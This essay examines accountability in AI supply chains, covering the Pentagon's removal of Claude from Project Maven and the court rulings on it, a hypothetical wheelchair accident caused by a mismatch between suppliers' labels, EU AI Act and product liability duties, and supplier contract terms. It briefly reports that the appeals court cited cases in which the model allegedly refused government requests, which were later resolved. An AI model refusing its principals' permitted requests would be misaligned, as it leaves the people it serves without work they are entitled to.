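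Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the first designation was invalid and that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called this a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, even though the California ruling also stands.

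The appeals court's reasoning matters to anyone who builds with other companies' networks. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited cases in which the model had supposedly refused the government's requests, though Anthropic had since resolved them. If being able to update a model makes its developer a risk, one could argue that nearly every company that trains the models it sells is a risk too.

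Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request in October. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before the formal determination and found the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in the commentary *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

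### How far the removal has gone

Nobody in this dispute claimed that Claude was bad at its job in Maven. The department removed a working component for contractual reasons, while the platform was in heavy use. According to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems in June. The later accounts of its progress don't fit together well:

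| Date in 2026 | Source | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | Hegseth | Six months to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 10 September | Michael | About 90 percent of classified work moved; all Maven work moved "months ago" |
| 5 October | Pentagon statement | The department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" |
| 5 October | BBC's sources | Claude in use until the week before, including in operations against Iran |
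| 20 November | Michael | No use of Claude for "war activities" or supply chain activities |

Michael's September remarks appear in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By his own figures, the department had missed its August deadline. His claim about Maven is hard to reconcile with the BBC's report, in which several people said Claude was embedded in the platform and still widely used. They spoke anonymously, but they included contractors who work with the Pentagon on AI. Michael had an interest in showing that the move was going well. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had added the new models to Maven months before the last analysts stopped using Claude.

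Michael's November answer is narrower than the October statement because it does not exclude uses unrelated to war. He gave it in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is a broader description than the company gives. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

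Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who now works at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play". An engineer interviewed by Jiang and colleagues had used the same phrase to praise public models. An analyst who has worked with Claude for a year knows how to phrase a request and which answers to distrust, and the connecting code probably contains settings chosen for that model. The replacement makes different mistakes, so the analyst's knowledge and the old test results become less useful.

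Michael's account is the only public evidence of the replacements' quality. He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them", but he gave no figures on how often each model misread an image or a document.

### Eight suppliers and a menu of chatbots

On 1 May the Pentagon expanded the list of AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The starting figure of one is debatable, because the February report on Michigan Public's site had already described xAI as the second company approved for classified use.

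In a commentary for Federal News Network, the technology researcher Roslyn Layton assigns the eight suppliers to different layers, so they don't provide eight interchangeable models. OpenAI and Google provide advanced models, and Reflection provides models whose parameters the customer can inspect. Nvidia supplies computing hardware, and SpaceX supplies connectivity. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business provide the means to run it all at scale.

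The department's general chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, is a simpler system that opened in December 2025 for some 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute kept Claude out, and the other two arrived on 31 August, almost nine months after the portal opened, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The 30-day target is for new models, and approving a new supplier may take longer, but the delay shows that the department was far from adopting models monthly. There seems to be no public figure for how often it has met the target.

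All three models may handle sensitive but unclassified data, and ChatGPT's announced uses were planning, policy, logistics and administration. An official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no programming interface. If so, other software can't call the models, and their answers reach other systems only when a person enters them.

GenAI.mil therefore lets users choose among separate models, an arrangement that Sens and colleagues called the alternative pattern. A mistake by Gemini doesn't change what Grok receives, and the department can drop one model without retesting the other two. Users still rely on the answers, and someone who trusts two chatbots when they agree is treating them as redundant networks, even though models from different companies often make the same errors.

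Maven may be a different kind of system, in which models depend on one another. Suppose a vision network labels a truck in drone footage as a missile launcher, and a language model then writes a brief from the labels. The brief will repeat the mistake, whichever company's language model wrote it. If the language model examines the footage itself, it doesn't depend on the vision network's labels, but each replacement language model brings new errors in reading images.

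The public accounts are consistent with either design. The BBC's sources said that visual data went into Claude and other language models, but not whether another network had processed it first. Toh and Mullins name Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a computer vision company, among the firms that followed Google into Project Maven. This makes a chain of unrelated networks plausible but doesn't show that one exists today. The accounts also leave open whether the language models were alternatives or checked each other's output. They don't link any particular strike to a particular model or describe the tests the combined system had to pass after Claude's removal.

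### Speed, independence and testing

A main reason officials gave for the policy was competition with other countries. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that the department couldn't work with models that were "months or years old". Michael added that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Critics tend to overlook a safety argument for the policy. Newer models are often more accurate, so an analyst with last year's model may make mistakes that the new one would have avoided.

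The second reason is independence from any one company. Michael called it a mistake, regardless of the dispute, for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", since the model's developer might fall behind. The events of 2026 support him on this point. The department needed more than seven months to stop using one supplier, and it would have been in serious trouble if that supplier had suddenly gone bankrupt.

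Layton goes further and sees using several suppliers as a safeguard, because the government can compare models and inspect some of them, though she concedes that it makes integration harder. Having more suppliers protects the department against losing a model, but not against a wrong answer from the one it is running.

Kane and Chaudhry make the most detailed case that testing hasn't kept up. They call the removal of many old barriers long overdue, but they object that the department tests systems as if they stayed fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark from the spring of 2025 on which advanced models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Companies have since replaced those models. Kane and Chaudhry also worry that well-written recommendations with exact coordinates lead people to defer to the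 machine.

Their best argument is that operators learn not to trust a model, and stop using it, if nobody has worked out how it fails, so a hurried evaluation defeats the purpose of the deadline. They add that the department promised first demonstrations of its priority AI projects by July, missed that date and said nothing about their status. One of these projects would develop AI agents for battle management, up to what Hegseth called "kill chain execution".

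The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the office responsible since 2022 for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. That was the month after Hegseth issued the 30-day rule, and an office with three people can't examine many new models a month. The count predates the expansion to eight suppliers, and the office may have hired people since. It measures staffing rather than the quality of tests, which other parts of the department also carry out.

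The CDAO, which has to meet the 30-day target, has been called the Super Intelligence Office since 13 November. Its programmes, including its support for Maven, continue as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that experts want the office to publish more about its work, as the CDAO used to.

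## Who is responsible when the combined system fails?

Suppose the hospital shuttle has passed its early trials and now runs at 20 kilometres per hour without an attendant. A man in a wheelchair comes along a side path at one metre per second and enters the shuttle's path when it is 5 metres away. It hits him at about 15 kilometres per hour and breaks his leg. The accident is as invented as the shuttle. The company's log covers the three seconds before he entered the path:

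| Component | Output | Why it met its specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector (supplier A) | A box around the man in every image | The boxes fit his outline well enough |
| Classifier (supplier B) | "Other" | Supplier B's label list puts wheelchairs under "other" |
| Path predictor (supplier C) | He stays where he is | In supplier C's training data, "other" meant bins and traffic cones |
| Planner (the company) | Continue at full speed | No forecast put anything on the route |

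The laser scanner's braking rule also worked. It triggered the brakes as soon as the man entered the path, but the shuttle needs about 8 metres to stop. The shuttle travelled 2.8 metres before the brakes took hold, and in the remaining 2.2 metres it slowed only from 20 to 15 kilometres per hour.

Each supplier can truthfully tell the injured man that its network worked as promised. The fault is in the connection, because two suppliers used the label "other" for different things and the company's code passed it from one network to the other. The company will reply that nobody can tell what "other" means from the files of numbers it bought, and that supplier C never published its list. But the company could have found the fault by pushing an empty wheelchair past the shuttle.

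### Records that show the cause

Investigators find this kind of cause by replaying the accident and changing one thing at a time. They give the path predictor the same positions with the label "pedestrian" instead of "other". If the new forecast shows the man entering the path, they know that the label mattered, and they can then compare the suppliers' definitions. This works only if somebody kept the right records:

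| Record | What investigators can check |
| --- | --- |
| Versions, settings and connecting code on the day | Whether the shuttle ran the configuration that the company had tested |
| Camera images and laser scans, with exact times | What the networks received |
| Every box, label, score, position and forecast | Where the error first appeared |
| Planner decisions, brake commands and measured speed | Whether the vehicle did what the software ordered |
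| Label definitions, conditions of use and known faults, as delivered | What each supplier had disclosed |
| Update notices and the tests repeated afterwards | Whether a change made earlier tests worthless |
| System-level test results and reported near misses | Whether the company already knew |

The NTSB could reconstruct the Uber crash because Uber's software had stored each label and predicted path. The shuttle company can afford to do the same. If an image takes up half a megabyte, recording five images a second for 12 hours produces 108 gigabytes a day, and six months of images fit on a hard drive or two. Privacy is the harder problem, since the images show patients. The company could keep the networks' outputs from every trip, but images only from the minutes around hard braking or a complaint. It would then have no images of a near miss that nobody noticed.

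If one of the networks is a paid online service, investigators may be unable to replay the failure, because the provider may have replaced the version that was running when it happened.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of people affected by AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which few companies keep good records, so each can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which accountability fails, including gaps between organisations and causes that nobody can trace through a system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did. The injured man could use such a register to find out whom to ask, but it wouldn't contain the label definitions.

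### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets rules for how companies build and supervise AI systems, but it doesn't provide compensation for victims. In the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of regulated products.

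The shuttle's networks may well be safety components, but most of these duties don't apply to them directly. The amended AI Act exempts products under certain other EU laws from most of its provisions, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These products include motor vehicles, trains, drones and machinery, so the exemption applies whether regulators class the shuttle as a vehicle or a machine. The Act also exempts AI systems that serve only military purposes. Article 25, the provision on supply chains, would therefore not apply to a car like Uber's or a targeting system like Maven.

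The EU plans to close part of this gap through the separate laws on vehicles and machinery. According to the preamble of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, those laws will "in due course" adopt requirements that match Articles 8 to 15. These would cover subjects such as risk management, data, logs and accuracy, but not those in Article 25.

It does apply to medical devices. Suppose a manufacturer builds a radiotherapy machine with a camera network that stops the beam if the patient moves, and adds a language model that explains alarms to the staff:

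| Role | In this example | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer of the language model | Tell integrators what the model can and can't do |
| Component supplier | Seller of the camera network | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help the manufacturer gets |
| Provider of the high-risk system | The manufacturer, as integrator | Manage risks, test, correct faults, and keep technical documents for 10 years |
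| Deployer | The hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months, report serious incidents |

The manufacturer is the provider because it sells the machine under its own name. Under Article 25, another company takes over that role if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A hospital that retrained the camera network on its own patients might therefore become the provider.

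Davis and colleagues cite legal scholars who find it unclear how much an integrator can change before these duties begin. Only general-purpose models have a numerical threshold. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Few integrators come close to that.

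When a new company takes over the role of provider, the original provider has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand, in a single sentence of its terms, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Separately, anyone who supplies parts for a high-risk system must sign a written agreement, except people who publish free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

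The duties on high-risk systems haven't started yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, such as the radiotherapy machine. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow national authorities. The postponement also covers Article 25, but the duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025. A system already on the market when its date arrives generally comes under the new rules only after its design changes significantly.

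Under the amendments, a component now counts as having a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and the preamble says that functions such as convenience and user assistance don't qualify. A supplier might be tempted to call its pedestrian detector a comfort feature, but the label alone shouldn't help, because the definition of a safety component still includes any component whose failure endangers people.

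### Compensation under EU law

Whether the injured man gets any money depends mostly on product liability law. EU member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive imposes strict liability, so a victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Lawyers had long argued about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one explicitly covers it and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, extends strict liability to the makers of defective components.

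The man would have a good claim against the shuttle company. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and people in a hospital can expect a driverless shuttle to deal with wheelchairs. The company can't defend itself by pointing out that each network met its specification.

His claim against the suppliers is weaker. A component maker is liable if its own part was defective and made the whole product defective, but not if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. Supplier C would rely on this exception. The man's lawyer could answer that instructions and warnings are part of a product's safety, and that a network that accepts the label "other" without an explanation of its meaning is itself defective. If a court agreed, the man could claim the full sum from either company, and the two would have to divide it between themselves.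 No court has yet decided a case like this under the new rules.

The Directive also helps victims prove their case, which matters when the cause of a failure is hard to trace through several networks. A court can order a company to disclose relevant records and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect when the victim shows that one is likely. The company may rebut this presumption, but that is hard without logs. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, since a victim normally has three years to sue.

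Retraining may also shift liability. Under the Directive, a company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original maker's control becomes its manufacturer. Training the path predictor further on the detector's real output would probably make the shuttle safer, but supplier C could then argue that the network is no longer its product. The victim would lose little, because the shuttle company is liable anyway, but the company would be much less likely to recover the damages from supplier C.

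The Directive does not cover free software that nobody supplies commercially. If the shuttle company downloads a detector from a hobbyist's page and puts it in a shuttle, only the company is responsible for the result.

### US practice

The United States has no general federal law on product liability, so the rules vary by state. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that many courts consult, treats components much as the Directive does. The seller of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in an integration that made the combined system defective. Supplier C would therefore run a greater risk of liability if it had sent engineers to help the shuttle company connect its network. This rule may discourage suppliers from giving the help that integrators need.

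The US and Europe differ more on proof. Under the *Restatement*, the victim of a faulty design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which usually requires paid experts. But US claimants can demand a company's internal documents before trial, often more of them than a European court would order.

US law is also less settled on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the design of its app. *Law at the Speed of AI* points to California's case against OpenAI as a test of whether laws written for people can deal with breaches by AI models and agents.

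US juries often divide responsibility by percentage. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal 2019 crash that involved its Autopilot software, and the driver 67 percent. That split between a carmaker and a driver gives little idea of how a jury would divide fault among three suppliers of neural networks. In many states a defendant pays only its own share of the compensation, so a victim may lose much of the money if the main defendant is bankrupt.

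Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, military suppliers can avoid state-law claims about design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This defence fits a helicopter built to order better than a commercial language model that the Pentagon adopts after its public release. Toh and Mullins observe that the military mostly rents such technology and has limited capacity to oversee it.

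### Why each developer expects someone else to check

Legal duties matter less if the people who could prevent an accident don't think doing so is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners, from data labellers to builders of finished products. They asked which questions in responsible-AI guidelines the practitioners saw as theirs to answer. Many felt they lacked the power and skills to answer them, or that the questions were the job of someone earlier or later in the chain.

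As Widder (2023) explains in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, the cause is partly that developers build software in modules, so that nobody has to know how every part works, only how to use it. This is good practice, and no one could build large systems otherwise. But answering a question about the whole system takes knowledge of several modules, which the method is meant to spare people. In the shuttle example, supplier B's staff would assume that the customer checks whether the labels suit its vehicle, while the company's programmers would assume that the suppliers are responsible for labels.

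Widder's proposals include stating more clearly who is responsible for which task and improving the interfaces between modules so that more knowledge passes through them. One small improvement to the interfaces would be to supply a label list with every network. He also suggests that problems might be solved without modular supply chains, but a company with a 26-week deadline is unlikely to try that.

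The interviews were about ethics guidelines, which most companies can ignore without penalty. Engineers who work under a car or aviation standard have assigned safety roles and may feel more responsible. The study also covers only what people thought, so it can't show how often the attitude caused harm.

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what a company can know about its supply chain the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms one step further along. The shuttle company knows supplier A, for example, but may not know which public network supplier A started from or whose images it used. Supplier A doesn't know about the hospital's wheelchairs. A risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and often nobody in the chain has both.

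A large provider also has more power than a small customer, because it can easily do without that customer, while the customer may depend on it for its whole product. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers use this power to write contracts that let them change or withdraw a service at will and that disclaim responsibility for the results of its use. They mostly discuss online AI services from companies such as Amazon and Google. An integrator that runs its networks on its own hardware is less exposed.

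Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act because it could make a customer responsible for how a network was trained and tested, while the developer that trained it had no obligations. The duty to cooperate in Article 25 of the final Act addresses part of this problem. The criticism still applies to suppliers that use the exemption and forbid high-risk use.

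Some accidents may be no one's fault. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that systems with many tightly connected parts will eventually fail in ways that their operators can't understand. The wheelchair accident isn't one of these, because anyone who compared the label lists would have seen the problem.

### Is one accountable integrator enough?

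Many engineers and lawyers would simply hold the integrator responsible and let it arrange the rest by contract. The shuttle company chose the networks, wrote the connecting code and set the opening date. It is the only party that can test the whole vehicle, and it can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't answer questions. The victim deals with one company and doesn't need to understand neural networks. Carmakers already work roughly like this with their layers of suppliers.

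A method from legal theory supports the same conclusion. Williams and Yampolskiy describe work by the scholar Lior, who treats everyone involved in an AI accident as a network and looks for the liable party partly by counting each party's connections. In the shuttle's case, the company has the most connections, since it deals with all three suppliers, the hospital and the passengers.

This view seems right in the wheelchair accident. No supplier knew both label lists. The company could have asked for them, and a single test would have shown the problem. If the company could pass the cost on to the suppliers, it would have less reason to run such tests.

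Suppose instead that supplier A installs a new version of the detector overnight, without notice, and the new version misses people in hospital gowns. The company's tests were good, but they covered the old version. Holding only the company responsible would punish the one party that couldn't have known, and would give supplier A no reason to change how it releases updates. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the final user of a system may not know about its risks because suppliers keep them confidential or are unaware of them, or because the risks come from the way several companies' technologies interact. It proposes keeping that user primarily responsible but giving the others duties based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

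Contracts could cover the gown accident too, if supplier A had promised to give notice. But a contract doesn't ensure that there is enough money to compensate the victim. Suppose a court awards the victim 3 million euros, the shuttle company has insurance for 1 million, and its contract limits supplier A's liability to a year's licence fee of 40,000 euros. If the company has little else, it goes bankrupt and the victim receives about a third of the award. The Directive reduces this risk in Europe, because a victim can sue the maker of a defective component directly and isn't bound by a limit in someone else's contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the related point that recording a company as the owner of a system doesn't by itself make it responsible for layers it can't control.

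Even when a single company integrates the whole system, it may not be held legally responsible for a failure. Uber's own division put together the test car involved in the Tempe death, but the driver was the only person convicted over it.

Victims benefit from having a single integrator to turn to first, but the arrangement works poorly if no other company has duties. European law comes close to combining a single first contact with duties for other companies for medical devices and, through the Directive, for compensation. It is weaker on vehicles, which do not yet have an equivalent of Article 25 requiring suppliers to share what they know. Outside auditors don't fill the gap, because they seldom examine how the parts fit together.

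### What the supplier contracts should contain

Until the law requires more, a vehicle company gets information from its suppliers only if its contracts require it. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, may publish voluntary model contract terms for high-risk systems. The shuttle company could start by covering the following subjects in its contracts.

The supplier should make no changes without the company's approval, and it should give more notice than the company needs for testing. If the system-level test takes six weeks and the supplier gives only 30 days' notice, the company must either run an untested configuration or stop the service. The supplier should report dangerous faults immediately, even before it has a repair, so that the company can reduce the shuttle's speed or suspend the service. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a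 safety update, so the supplier has good reason to send updates quickly, but the company has equally good reason to test them first.

To test the combined system, the company building it needs to run each network on the company's own images and see every score as well as the final label. It also needs the label definitions, the conditions in the training data and the known faults. If a supplier regards its training data as a trade secret, an independent laboratory could examine them in confidence. Investigators should have the same access after an accident. The supplier should keep a copy of every version it delivered. Ten years would be a sensible period, because the right to claim under the Directive normally expires ten years after a product reaches the market.

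Without a contract term on withdrawal, a customer can lose a network without warning, as Belo lost access to Claude in Davis and colleagues' example. The shuttle company's original plan set aside 20 weeks for choosing suppliers, adapting the networks and testing the whole shuttle, so the company would need at least that much notice before a supplier withdrew a network, and more if the connecting code had to change. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and missed that deadline. A supplier can also deposit a copy of the network with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt.

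The limit on the supplier's liability should reflect the harm its network can do, and the supplier should carry insurance to cover that liability. Many small suppliers will refuse these terms, and the Directive lets an integrator waive its claim against a very small software maker. The integrator then has to buy more insurance itself.

Suppliers can fairly object that a firm with 500 customers can't maintain 500 old versions, and that a customer that postpones every update keeps running a network with known faults. Supporting the last two versions for a year each would be a reasonable compromise. A large buyer can insist on more. President Trump's June memorandum, for example, requires that no company be able to materially change a national security system without the government's approval. If a shuttle company asked a big provider for the same promise, the provider would probably offer only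 its standard terms. The shuttle company may do better with a slightly less accurate detector whose supplier agrees to freeze the version and hand over the label list.

The 26-week plan allowed four weeks to choose three suppliers and sign contracts with them, which is enough time to accept their standard terms but probably not to negotiate changes.
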